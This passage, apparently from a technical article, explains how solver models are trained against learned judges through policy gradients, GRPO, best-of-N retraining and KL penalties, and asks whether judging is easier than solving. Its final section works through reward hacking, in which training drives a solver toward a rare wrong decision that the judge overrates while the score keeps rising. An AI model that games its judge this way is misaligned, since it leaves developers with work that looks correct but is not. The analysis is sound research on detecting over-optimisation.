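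The generator learned to draw one dominant blob with a few negligible specks around it, while a generator trained without the classifier did not trend towards connected images. The evidence is modest, mainly training curves and sample images from a toy dataset, but it shows that a learned judge can be useful even when a program can compute the true score, because the judge provides a gradient that the program lacks.

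Developers now use the same method on large image and video generators. Most of these are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over a series of steps. Sending a gradient back through every step takes a lot of memory. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one remedy, sending the gradient back through only the last few steps.

*Diffusion-DRF* (2026) does this for video. Its judge is a frozen vision-language model, a network that takes in pictures and text and produces text. The method turns each prompt into several yes-or-no questions about the video and prepares the desired answer to each, with a short explanation. The reward is the log-probability that the judge assigns to the prepared answer after processing the solver's video. Because the words of the answer are fixed, this probability varies smoothly with the pixels, so the method can differentiate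 it even though the judge normally produces text.

Training raised the generator's score on VBench-2.0, a set of video quality tests, from 52.99 to 55.38. In blind comparisons, people preferred the trained generator's videos 29% of the time and the original's 17% of the time, and had no preference in the rest. The generator still collapsed if training continued beyond about 3,000 steps.

The chain rule relies entirely on dJ/dy, the slope of the judge's score, even though the judge isn't trained to get this slope right. Cross-entropy makes the scores accurate on the training decisions, but the slopes can still be useless. For example, adding 0.01 sin(1000y) to a perfect judge changes each score by at most 0.01 while changing the slope by up to 10.

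In *How to Learn a Useful Critic?*, D'Oro and Jaśkowski (2020) criticized deterministic policy gradients because the solver uses only the slope of the value function, which is usually trained only on values. They proved that the error in the solver's gradient is at most a constant times the average error in that slope. When they trained the slope directly, using a learned model of the environment, the solver learned at least as fast as three baselines on every simulated control task they tried. Training on the slope alone tended to fail, so they kept the error in the values as a second term in the loss.

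Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) encountered the problem with a video judge in *FewStepRL*. Their method moves each sample a short distance in the direction of the judge's slope and trains the solver towards the result, so only the direction of the slope matters. Running the judge at its released, lower numerical precision changed its score by only about 0.003 but changed the slope's direction substantially, so they had to run it at higher precision.

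The slope is even less reliable away from the judge's training data. A network returns a score and a slope for any input. If a judge of room temperatures learned from examples between 15 and 25 degrees, and its score was still rising at 25, its slope may well point upwards at 60. The solver's updates follow the slope, so training can push the solver's outputs outside the range the judge learned from, which is one way a solver comes to exploit its judge.

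### The policy gradient

A solver that writes text or fills in a timetable has no usable dy/dθ. A small change in its weights usually leaves the chosen word the same, and occasionally replaces it with another. But the probability of each choice does change smoothly, and so does the solver's average score on a task:

S(θ) = Σ π(y|x) J(x,y)

The sum runs over all possible decisions, which are far too many to list. Since ∇π = π ∇log π, the gradient of the average score is

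∇S = Σ π(y|x) J(x,y) ∇log π(y|x)

The policy gradient is an average over the solver's decisions, so training can estimate it from samples. The solver produces a decision, the judge scores it, and training moves the weights by a small multiple of J(x,y) ∇log π(y|x). Imitation learning uses the same ∇log π term, so the policy gradient in effect treats each of the solver's own decisions as an example to imitate, weighted by its score.

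This formula does not use the judge's slope, so the judge can be anything that returns a number, such as a program, a person, or a network that writes a critique before giving its score.

Suppose a task has three possible decisions, A, B and C, and only A is correct. The solver has one adjustable number, or logit, for each decision, and the probability of a decision is proportional to e raised to its logit. The derivative of log π(y) with respect to the logit of decision k is 1 − π(k) if y is k, and −π(k) otherwise. Substituting this into the formula gives π(k) × (J(k) − S) as the gradient with respect to the logit of k.

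| Decision | True correctness | Solver's probability | Judge's score | Gradient on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | +0.088 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.130 |
| C | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.042 |

The average score S is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46. C is wrong, but its score of 0.6 is above the average, so training makes it more likely. After one step of size 1, the probabilities are about 0.225 for A, 0.452 for B and 0.322 for C, so C has gained almost as much as A. The update depends on how each decision's score compares with the solver's current average, so a mediocre decision can gain probability when the solver often makes worse ones.

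In this example the error is temporary. C's probability peaks at about 0.37 after five steps and then falls, because the average score has risen to nearly 0.6 and C no longer scores above it. With enough steps the solver almost always chooses A, but only because the judge gives A the highest score. In a real solver the logits share weights across tasks, so making C more likely here may strengthen the same mistake on other tasks.

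### Baselines and GRPO

In the raw formula every score is positive, so a sample of B pushes B's probability up, if only a little. B declines on average because samples of A and C push their own probabilities up more. With few samples this makes for erratic training. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the score:

∇S = average of (J(x,y) − b) ∇log π(y|x)

Subtracting a baseline b from the score does not change the average gradient estimate, as long as b does not depend on the sampled decision. The subtracted term averages to b Σ π ∇log π, which equals b times the gradient of Σ π. That gradient is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The baseline does reduce the noise. In the example, a baseline of 0.46 reduces the variance of the single-sample estimate of the gradient on A's logit from 0.101 to 0.019, while the mean stays at 0.088.

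The average score for the task is a good baseline, but the developers do not know it. Many methods train a value function to estimate it, which means training another large network. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the average score of several decisions on the same task instead. As *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) sets it out, the solver makes K decisions on the task, and each gets an advantage

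A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + ε)

where R_i is the decision's reward, here the judge's score, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a group of four consists of A, B, B and C, the scores are 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Their mean is 0.475 and their standard deviation is 0.295. The advantages are then about +1.44 for A, −0.93 for each B and +0.42 for C.

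The group mean includes the score of the decision it is used to assess. This is harmless, although it seems to break the condition on b. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that subtracting the mean of the whole group gives the same result as subtracting the mean of the other samples, apart from a constant factor. For A in the group above, the mean of the other three scores is 0.333 and the difference is 0.567. Multiplying by 3/4 gives 0.425, the same as subtracting the group mean (0.9 − 0.475). *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) compares this baseline with no baseline and with the true average that a perfect value function would supply. It proves that GRPO in essence matches the version that uses the true average, which statisticians call an oracle property.

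Dividing by the standard deviation changes what training optimises. A pair of decisions with scores of 0.50 and 0.52 gets the same advantages, −1 and +1, as a pair with scores of 0.10 and 0.90. When the score comes from a learned judge, a gap of 0.02 may be noise, but the division gives it the same weight as a gap of 0.80. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division. Another, DAPO, discards groups in which every reward is the same, since their advantages are all zero and the solver learns nothing from them.

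GRPO makes several updates from each batch of samples, so it also limits how far one batch can move the solver. It multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the decision's current probability to its probability when the solver sampled it. Once that ratio moves too far in the direction the advantage favours, such as above 1.2 for a good decision, the sample stops contributing to the gradient.

The main weakness of the policy gradient is that the solver learns only from decisions it already makes. If the solver chose the correct decision once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 would contain it less than 2% of the time. In the other groups, training would only teach the solver which wrong decisions the judge scores higher. Each decision also receives a single score, so a low score for a timetable does not show which shift is at fault. For an image, the chain rule gives a separate direction in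 which to change each part.

For continuous decisions, developers can use either the policy gradient or the deterministic policy gradient. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that if the solver's decision is a computed value plus random noise, the policy gradient turns into the deterministic one as the noise shrinks to zero. In practice, the deterministic method computes the slope of the judge's score by differentiating through the judge, while the policy gradient estimates the slope by trying many decisions.

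Lin and colleagues compared methods that use the judge's slope with methods that use only its scores, in one codebase and on generators that need only four denoising steps. The image reward was the sum of three learned scores for image quality and agreement with the prompt. Two slope methods raised the reward from 1.450 to 1.64 and 1.62. Five score-only methods, which compared scores within groups of 24 images, reached between 1.46 and 1.52. On GenEval2, a separate test of whether images match their prompts, the slope methods scored 0.45 and 0.46, and the score-only methods scored at most 0.41. The slope methods also took less time per training iteration.

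Lin and colleagues could not use the gradient when the reward was how accurately text-reading software read words in the image, because that accuracy has no gradient. The best score-based method raised the accuracy from 0.50 to about 0.94. On video, the gradient-based methods ended slightly below their starting reward of 16.54, while the best score-based method reached 17.93. Memory limits had forced the team to compute the gradient from 21 of the 81 frames, each decoded separately, and part of the reward had no gradient. None of the seven methods clearly improved the videos on a separate benchmark. Each result comes from a single run, so the large differences on images are more trustworthy than the small ones.

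### Retraining on the best samples

Developers can also avoid reinforcement learning altogether. The solver makes N decisions on each task, the judge scores them, and the developers keep the highest-scoring one. They then train the solver on the kept decisions as if they were model answers, with the loss

L = −(average of log π(y|x) over the kept decisions)

and repeat the process with the improved solver. This needs only scores, and it uses the same code as ordinary imitation, so it is the simplest method to set up. It is equivalent to a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for kept decisions and 0 for the rest, at least for the first update after each round of sampling.

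Best-of-N selection, the method that Cobbe and colleagues used on maths problems, begins in the same way, but the system returns the highest-scoring decision and changes no weights, so the solver doesn't improve. The solver also has to generate N decisions every time someone uses the system. But the developers can correct or replace the judge at any time, whereas a retrained solver keeps whatever it learned from the old judge's mistakes.

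With the three decisions above and N = 4, best-of-N returns A if at least one sample is A, which has probability 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59. It returns B only if all four samples are B, which has probability 0.5⁴ = 0.06, and it returns C the remaining 0.35 of the time. A solver that learned perfectly from many such selections would produce A, B and C with these probabilities in a single attempt. A second round of sampling and retraining would raise A to 0.97. With N = 2, the first round would leave C ahead of A, at 0.39 against 0.36, because the solver proposes C more often and C loses only when A is also in the sample.

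If none of the samples is correct, this method trains the solver on a wrong decision with full weight. With N = 4, that happens 41% of the time in the first round. To prevent it, the developers could keep only decisions above a fixed score, but the judge's errors would then have a more lasting effect. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter in the example keeps A and C and discards B. The solver then chooses A 40% of the time and C 60%, and further rounds change nothing because the filter accepts both and ignores the difference between their scores of 0.9 and 0.6. With either method, the solver learns nothing directly from rejected decisions, whereas a policy gradient with a baseline makes them less likely.

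### Limiting the change with a KL penalty

Left to run, the policy gradient moves all the probability to the decision with the highest score. Developers often want to keep the solver close to a reference model, usually the solver as it was before this training, which already writes fluent text or sensible timetables. They therefore maximise

E[J(x,y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where E is the average over the solver's decisions. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the same decisions. It is zero when the solver matches the reference model and positive otherwise. The constant β sets the cost of moving away.

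The best possible solver under this objective has an exact formula. Define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(J(x,y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(J(x,y)/β) over all decisions, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

J(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z

Substituting this for J in the objective, the two terms containing log π_ref cancel, which leaves

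β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on the solver. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique optimum. Under π*, each decision's probability is its reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

In the example, with the solver's starting probabilities as the reference, the optimum depends on β as follows:

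| β | A (correct) | B (wrong) | C (wrong) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.002 | 0.07 | 0.88 |

Under a strong penalty, C is still more likely at the optimum than it was before training. It becomes less likely than it was before training only when β is small enough for the gap between 0.9 and 0.6 to matter.

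If the developers use log J as the reward, which corresponds to the loss −log J, and set β to 1, the formula becomes π* ∝ π_ref × J. If J is the probability that a decision is correct, then by Bayes' rule π* is the distribution left after sampling many decisions from the reference model and discarding the incorrect ones. In the example, π* is 0.39 each for A and C and 0.22 for B.

In practice, training estimates the penalty from samples. The version of GRPO in *Unbiased Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) penalizes each token by ρ − log ρ − 1, where ρ is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the solver. This amount is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise, and its average over tokens sampled from the solver equals the KL divergence.

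The penalty contains no information about true correctness. The optimum multiplies the reference model's ratio of A's probability to C's by exp((J(A) − J(C))/β), so the judge's ranking determines the direction of the shift and β only scales its size. If the judge had given C a score of 0.95, the optimum would have raised C's probability relative to A's at every value of β.

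## Whether judging is easier than solving

The case for a separate judge rests on the assumption that a correct decision is easier to recognise than to find. If this holds, a solver can become better than the people who supervised it. Suppose the ward manager finds a valid timetable in only 70% of weeks, because the search takes hours, but marks finished timetables correctly 98% of the time. A solver that imitates the manager's timetables copies the invalid ones too. A judge trained on the manager's marks can reward valid timetables that the manager would never have found. Christiano and colleagues used this approach to train a simulated robot to do a backflip. People could see which of two clips looked more like a backflip, but they could hardly have written down the forces for each joint.

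In their 2018 paper on reward modeling, Leike and colleagues explicitly assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. But they note that when the answer is just yes or no, checking it may take as much work as producing it. Asking for an explanation as well can restore the advantage, because an explanation is usually easier to check than to write.

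Judging could be easier than solving in several ways. It may take less computation, it may take fewer examples to learn, or the same model may do it more accurately. One of these can be true without the others. For example, a login system can check a password almost instantly, but a network could not learn to recognise the right password from any practical number of rejected ones.

### Computation per decision

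Complexity theory makes the claim about computation precise. Roughly, the class NP contains the problems whose solutions a program can check quickly, and the class P contains those that a program can also solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe P and NP are different, which would mean that some problems have solutions that a program can check quickly but not find quickly. Timetabling with written rules is in NP. A program can check a timetable against the rules one by one, but there are 10²¹ ways to fill 21 shifts from a staff of ten, far too many to try.

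Everyday tasks vary more in whether checking is easier than solving. The AI researcher Jason Wei gives several examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A Sudoku takes far longer to solve than to check, while adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. A new diet takes one sentence to propose and years to test. An answer key or a good set of test cases, once prepared, can also make a slow check fast.

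From such cases Wei derives a "verifier's law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. He lists five properties that make a task suitable:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions, not only pass or fail them.

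A frozen judge can quickly score and rank many candidate solutions to almost any task, such as thousands of timetables in parallel. It does not create agreement about what makes a solution good, and how closely its scores match real quality depends on its training. A learned judge can therefore make a task look easy to verify when it has only made scoring fast and parallel.

Wei supports the law by observing that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he adds that a benchmark that was hard to verify would be unlikely to become popular. The benchmark record therefore contains few tasks that would test the law.

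The argument from P and NP has the same weakness. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the conjecture that P ≠ NP implies only that some of these problems are hard to solve. It doesn't apply to tasks that are hard to check, and developers may want a learned judge for those tasks.

Some tasks are easier to solve than to judge. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops running, because a single line that prints a word will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will stop. A computer can also quickly multiply two large primes, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to confirm that a given large number is the product of exactly two primes.

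A judge does not have to classify every program correctly. It could accept only programs without loops or recursive calls, which always halt, and reject everything else. This judge would reject many good programs, but the solver could learn to write the kind the judge accepts. Wrongly rejecting good decisions does much less harm than accepting bad ones, as the earlier arithmetic on weak solvers showed. Many websites similarly let visitors enter simple formatting but not web code, because harmless code is hard to recognise. Developers can also require the solver to submit a proof with its program, so the judge only has to check the proof.

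Waiting for a program that the judge can check fails if every good solution is one it cannot check. The judge must also recognise which programs it cannot check. A learned judge may give a score of 0.98 to a program with a flaw it cannot detect, and so accept it instead of waiting for a clearer one. The risk is greatest when an adversary chooses the program to deceive the judge. Training a solver has a similar effect without any intent to deceive, because it makes highly scored decisions more likely, including false positives.

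A critic can make the judge's task easier by pointing out specific flaws, so that the judge only has to check them instead of searching for them. It is hard to establish that a large program has no security hole, but once someone has pointed out a particular hole, a tester can confirm it by carrying out the attack. If the critic finds nothing, however, the program may still have a flaw. Missed flaws can matter more in training than in auditing. An auditor who catches half of all frauds may deter most people from trying, but a training run that samples millions of decisions will come across many flaws that pass the check, and will reinforce them.

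The scheme can also work when judging takes more computation than solving. The judge that Zhang and colleagues built writes 32 critiques of each solution, which probably takes more computation than writing the solution did. Developers can accept this if the verdicts are good enough. They often cannot afford more labels from people, so the number of examples a judge needs may matter more than the computation needed to run it.

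### Examples needed to learn

Developers who have collected human comparisons can fit the solver to them directly, raising the probability of preferred outputs relative to rejected ones, as in direct preference optimization (DPO). Or they can train a judge on the comparisons and then train the solver against the judge. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) cites academic, industrial and open-source results in which the second method does better. In principle, training a judge first should not help, because all the information about people's preferences comes from the same comparisons, and the solver's own samples add none.

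They first prove that under ideal conditions both routes lead to the same solver. Any solver π defines a judge whose score is log π(y|x). Suppose the developers consider only judges of this form, and the one that best fits the comparisons is log π̂(y|x). They then train a new solver to maximise its average score plus its entropy, the average of −log π(y|x), which rewards variety. The objective is

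E[log π̂(y|x) − log π(y|x)] = −KL(π‖π̂)

where E is the average over the new solver's decisions. As in the derivation for the KL penalty, the optimum is π = π̂, so the developers end up with the solver they would have found by fitting the comparisons directly. Swamy and colleagues prove a similar result for training with a reference model. Both proofs assume perfect optimisation and a family of judges that matches the family of solvers exactly.

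To explain why practice differs, they propose that for many tasks the definition of success is simpler than the method of achieving it. The comparisons are then enough to learn the judge but not to learn the solver directly. Once the developers have a simple judge, reinforcement learning only has to search the solvers that are best under some simple judge, a much smaller set than all possible solvers. The learner that Joshi and colleagues describe benefits from a small set of definitions in the same way.

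A standard result from learning theory shows how large the saving could be. Suppose a finite set of H candidates contains a perfect one. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that fits m random examples without a mistake has a true error rate of at most

(ln H + ln(1/δ)) / m

If there are 20 possible unwritten rules on the ward, each either in force or not, there are 2²⁰ possible definitions of a valid timetable, or about a million. About 1,700 marked timetables are enough to learn the definition to within 1% error with 95% confidence. If the solver can assign any of 50 timetable patterns to each of 1,000 types of week, there are 50¹⁰⁰⁰ possible solvers, and the same formula gives about 390,000 examples. But if a search procedure turns each definition of validity into one solver, only about a million of those solvers are worth considering.

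The comparison favours the judge more than it should. The formula gives a sufficient number of examples, but fewer may be enough. The two error rates also measure different things. A 1% error rate means that a solver fails in one week out of a hundred, but that a judge misjudges one in a hundred timetables of the kind the manager marked. A solver that searches for high scores may produce mostly timetables that the judge misjudges.

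Swamy and colleagues' explanation requires the definition of success to be simpler than the method for achieving it. That may hold for timetables but fail for vocabulary. A network needs to have learned the same word pairs to judge a word's translation as to produce it. The explanation also requires training to produce the simple judge, although the judge usually has the same architecture as the solver and could represent something far more complicated. Finally, it requires that reinforcement learning can find a solver that does well under that judge.

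Swamy and colleagues tested rival explanations by training small language models to write summaries that people prefer, using the same optimiser for both routes. The advantage might have come from staying closer to the reference model, from a computational benefit of sampling the solver's own outputs, or from the judge's ability to learn from a wider range of data. They found evidence that none of these fully explains the advantage, though they could not rule out that each contributes. They say their own explanation has the least evidence against it.

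### Accuracy of the same model

The generation-verification gap measures whether a model judges better than it solves. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define it by how much a model's solutions improve when the model filters them with its own verdicts. Let C(π) be the proportion of the solver's decisions that are correct. Filtering gives a new distribution,

π_J(y|x) ∝ π(y|x) w(J(x,y))

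where w converts a score into a weight, such as 1 for accepted decisions and 0 for rejected ones. The gap is C(π_J) − C(π). In the earlier table of 200 timetables, the solver was correct on 130, or 65%, and the judge accepted 170, of which 120 were correct, or 70.6%. The gap is therefore 5.6 percentage points.

A solver that is already 99% correct can gain at most one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each task by the largest possible gain. If the 200 timetables were all for one week, the relative gap would be 5.6/35, or 16%.

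Other studies compare the accuracy of a model's answers with the accuracy of its verdicts. The judge in the table accepts 92% of correct timetables and rejects 29% of incorrect ones, so its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is 60%. That is below the solver's 65%, yet filtering with this judge still raises the share of correct timetables. Whether judging is easier than solving can therefore depend on the measure, and a claim that it is easier is hard to interpret unless the measure is given.

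Song and colleagues measured their gap in seven families of open language models. Each model wrote 128 solutions to every problem in two maths test sets (1,320 grade-school problems and 5,000 competition problems) and then judged its own solutions. The models had been trained only to predict text, so the results show how well a model can judge without being trained to do so.

The smallest models, Qwen-2 with 0.5 billion weights and Llama-2 with 7 billion, had no gap under nearly all the judging methods. They solved a fair number of problems, but using their verdicts to filter their answers did not improve the results. With some methods, such as writing a justification before giving a score from 1 to 10, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used to train the model. Some medium-sized models also had no gap when the score was the probability they assigned to the word "Correct",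 but the medium and large models always had one when they wrote justifications.

When different models did the solving and the judging, the gap grew with a stronger judge and shrank with a stronger solver. Most models showed no gap on information lookup tasks or on reasoning tasks beyond their abilities. When Song and colleagues repeatedly retrained models on the models' own accepted solutions, the gap fell to about zero within a few rounds, regardless of model size, and the solutions became less varied.

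Training can create a gap between a model's ability to judge and its ability to solve. DeepSeek reported in DeepSeekMath-V2 that this gap was missing for written proofs until it trained a verifier.

A formula from Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, helps to explain why the gap disappears. Let the solver produce two decisions and the judge choose one. Let Δ be the difference in quality between them, and q the probability that the judge chooses the better one. The average gain over a single decision is

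gap = E[|Δ| (q − ½)]

The gain depends on how much the solver's decisions differ in quality and how much better than chance the judge can tell them apart. Suppose a solver is right 65% of the time, and the judge picks the correct decision 80% of the time from a mixed pair, which has one right decision and one wrong one. A pair is mixed with probability 2 × 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.455, and the judge beats chance on mixed pairs by 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the gain is 0.455 × 0.3, or 13.7 points. If the solver improves to 95% and the judge stays just as good, mixed pairs become rare and the gain falls to 2.9 points. The gain is the same for a solver that is right only 5% of the time. A small gain is therefore weak evidence of a poor judge unless the solver's accuracy is also known.

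Motwani and colleagues point out that the gap can also vanish because the judge can no longer tell the solver's decisions apart, or turn negative because the judge prefers the worse ones. They prove that, for small steps, training improves the solver only in proportion to the gap. If the reward is the share of comparisons that a decision wins, and a strong KL penalty β keeps the solver close to its current state, average quality changes by about gap/(2β), so a negative gap makes the solver worse.

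### Newly learned facts

Facts are a natural way to test whether judging can improve faster than solving, because researchers can control exactly what a model has read. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease, and wrote ten sentences expressing each one. They trained eight open models on the sentences, two sizes from each of four families. After each pass through the data, they tested whether the models could state the facts, accept correct statements and reject false ones. The training data contained no questions of these kinds.

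In every model, judging developed before answering. At one stage the models judged statements well above chance but almost never produced the right answer. This gap closed as training continued and both abilities approached their maximum, except in the smallest Phi-4 model, which still had a gap at the end. The training loss fell smoothly throughout, so developers could not have used it to locate the gap.

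Further training on unrelated facts reopened the gap. The models soon lost the ability to state the invented facts but kept more of their ability to recognise them. When Davidson and colleagues instead changed the answers in the training sentences, the models switched to giving the new answers but accepted both the new and the old as correct. A judge that accepted both would reward a solver for outdated answers. The training data included no statements that the old answers had become false, and Davidson and colleagues suggest that real updates rarely include them either.

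The study also tested commercial models from early 2026 on closing values of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The table gives averages over the three subjects, with the models set to reason only briefly. The last column, which is not from the study, shows the balanced accuracy a model would have if its verdicts were correct for every fact it could state and decided by coin toss for the rest. For a model that states a proportion g of the facts correctly, this is g + (1 − g)/2.

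| Model | Correct answers | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts if guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.725 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.825 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

Every model scores 18 to 39 points higher at judging than at answering, but these averages do not establish that the models recognise facts they cannot state. Except for GPT 5.4 Nano, every model's judging score is within two points of what guessing would produce. GPT 5.4 Nano has the largest difference, although its verdicts are less accurate than a coin toss. Some models also declined to answer many of the harder questions, which lowered their answering scores, but none declined to give a verdict.

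Narrower results from the same tests are more convincing. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of false ones. Its balanced accuracy was 84%, against the 75% expected if it knew half the scores and guessed the rest, and the difference exceeds the margin of error. The advantage of judging was smallest for the most and least familiar facts. The models could easily state and judge recent share prices, which appear in many documents, but could do neither for old lottery numbers. Results from both the commercial models and the invented facts suggest that judging a fact is easier than stating it when a model has seen the fact often enough to recognise it but not to recall it.

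Davidson and colleagues suggest this is why Song and colleagues found no gap for Qwen-2 on a set of factual questions. The model may have seen those facts so often that the gap had already closed. Another possible reason is the choice of wrong answers. Song and colleagues had the model judge its own mistakes, which it presumably found plausible, while Davidson and colleagues used false statements from other sources. A judge used to train a solver sees the solver's mistakes, so Song and colleagues' test is closer to how such a judge is used.

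### Creative writing

Stories have no answer key, so measuring a gap between judging and writing them requires a separate judge of quality. Motwani and colleagues used GPT-5.2, a much stronger model than the ones they tested. A small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote several stories for each prompt, compared every pair and chose the story that won the most comparisons. GPT-5.2 rated the chosen story above a single attempt more than half the time, even when Qwen3-4B had only two stories to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories, and it was larger for a model with 8 billion weights than for Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion.

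They then trained the small model using a frozen copy of itself as the judge. For each prompt, the solver wrote eight stories, and the judge compared them in pairs on one criterion at a time. The first criterion was whether the story followed the prompt. Every 100 steps, they added another of 13 criteria, such as believable characters or natural dialogue, and gave the newest one half of the total weight.

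Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories from the trained and untrained models. They preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time, and all three agreed on 70.8% of the comparisons. This evidence does not depend on GPT-5.2's judgments, and it supports the idea that a model's ability to judge stories can improve its writing. But the judge used criteria written by people, so the improvement does not come entirely from what the model could already recognise.

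Other judges also found an improvement, but not of the same size. GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model on 69.3% of a separate set of prompts, DeepSeek V3.2 on 65.4% and Claude 4.5 Opus on 59.2%. When the same judges scored each story on its own, Claude gave the trained model a slightly lower average score than the original, 40.0 against 40.8 out of 100.

The method produced larger gains in larger models. GPT-5.2 rated the trained version above the original in 54.6% of comparisons for a model with 0.6 billion weights, and in 75.2% for one with 14 billion. This matches the growth of the relative gap that Song and colleagues measured in maths.

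Motwani and colleagues also trained models on a single criterion for 200 steps. The stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined.

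## What happens when the solver exploits the judge's errors

The stories that kept improving on one criterion while their overall quality fell are a case of over-optimisation, in which training keeps raising the judge's score while true correctness stalls or falls. This can happen even with a judge that did very well on its test set. Mistakes on rare decisions hardly affect a test result, but training moves the solver towards whatever the judge scores highest. If the judge badly overrates one decision in a thousand, training can make that decision the solver's usual answer.

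### One overrated decision in a thousand

The earlier example had a correct decision, A, and two wrong ones, B and C. Suppose there is also a third wrong decision, D, which the untrained solver makes with probability 0.001 and the judge scores at 0.99. The probability of C falls by 0.001 to make room for it. If the developers accept scores above 0.7, the judge accepts A and D and rejects B and C, so it classifies 99.9% of the untrained solver's decisions correctly. A test on 200 of those decisions has an 82% chance of containing no D.

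As the KL penalty weakens (smaller β), the best possible solver changes as follows:

| β | A (correct) | B (wrong) | C (wrong) | D (wrong) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.299 | 0.001 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.002 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.002 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

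As β decreases, the probability of A peaks at about 0.97 near β = 0.056, then falls sharply. The average score keeps rising, so it can't be used to detect the turning point. At β = 0.01, the judge is right on about 2% of decisions, down from about 99.9%.

The turning point depends on how rare D is. Moving nearly all the probability to A gives a KL divergence of about ln 5, or 1.6, because A starts at 0.2. Moving it to D gives about ln 1,000, or 6.9. D's score is only 0.09 higher than A's, which outweighs the penalty on the extra 5.3 of divergence once β is below 0.09/5.3, or about 0.017.

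Best-of-N selection has a similar turning point. It returns A with probability 0.999^N − 0.799^N, which peaks at about 0.97 with 25 samples. With 1,000 samples, the probability falls to 0.37 because the samples probably include D. Cobbe and colleagues saw a similar decline beyond 400 solutions per problem.

A real training run may stop well short of the optimum in the table. The policy gradient can reinforce D only after the solver has sampled it, which at first happens about once in 1,000 decisions. A short run may therefore look safe even if a longer run would be unsafe.

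### Random error

The judge overrates D every time, so the solver can learn to repeat it. A random mistake depends on nothing that the solver controls. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, model what such mistakes cost in best-of-N selection. Each of N decisions has a true quality G and a judge's score P. Both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. Quality then splits into a part that the score predicts and a part that it does not:

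G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) Z

Z is random noise that is independent of the scores. Choosing the highest P reveals nothing about Z, so Z still averages zero for the chosen decision, and

average G of the chosen decision = ρ × average of the highest P

A judge with correlation ρ delivers a fraction ρ of the gain from an exact judge (ρ = 1). With 16 decisions, the highest score averages 1.77, so the average gain is 1.77 with an exact judge and 0.88 with a judge with ρ = 0.5.

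Sampling more decisions can make up for a noisy judge. When N is large, a noisy judge needs about N^(1/ρ²) decisions to match an exact judge that sees N. The formula overstates the number needed when N is small. For N = 4 and ρ = 0.5, it gives 256, while the exact calculation gives about 31. Under this model, selecting from more decisions always helps a little, so random error makes selection less efficient but cannot cause the collapse in the table.

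Reddy and Karmakar found that the correlation ρ was a poor predictor outside the model. In one test on short programs, a judge with a correlation of about 0.5 selected from 4,096 candidates and achieved only 0.32 of the quality of exact selection. Language models judging Python code had a correlation of only about 0.12, but with 32 candidates they achieved 0.74 of the quality of exact selection because they were good at picking the top candidates.

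Similar reasoning applies to a judge that only accepts or rejects. Suppose it accepts a fraction a of wrong decisions and rejects a fraction b of correct ones, at random. A correct decision then gets an average reward of 1 − b and a wrong one gets a, so the difference between them shrinks from 1 to k = 1 − a − b. If k is positive, training still moves in the right direction, but more slowly. With a KL penalty, the solver also ends up less accurate, because multiplying the reward differences by k has the same effect on the optimum as raising the penalty's weight from β to β/k.

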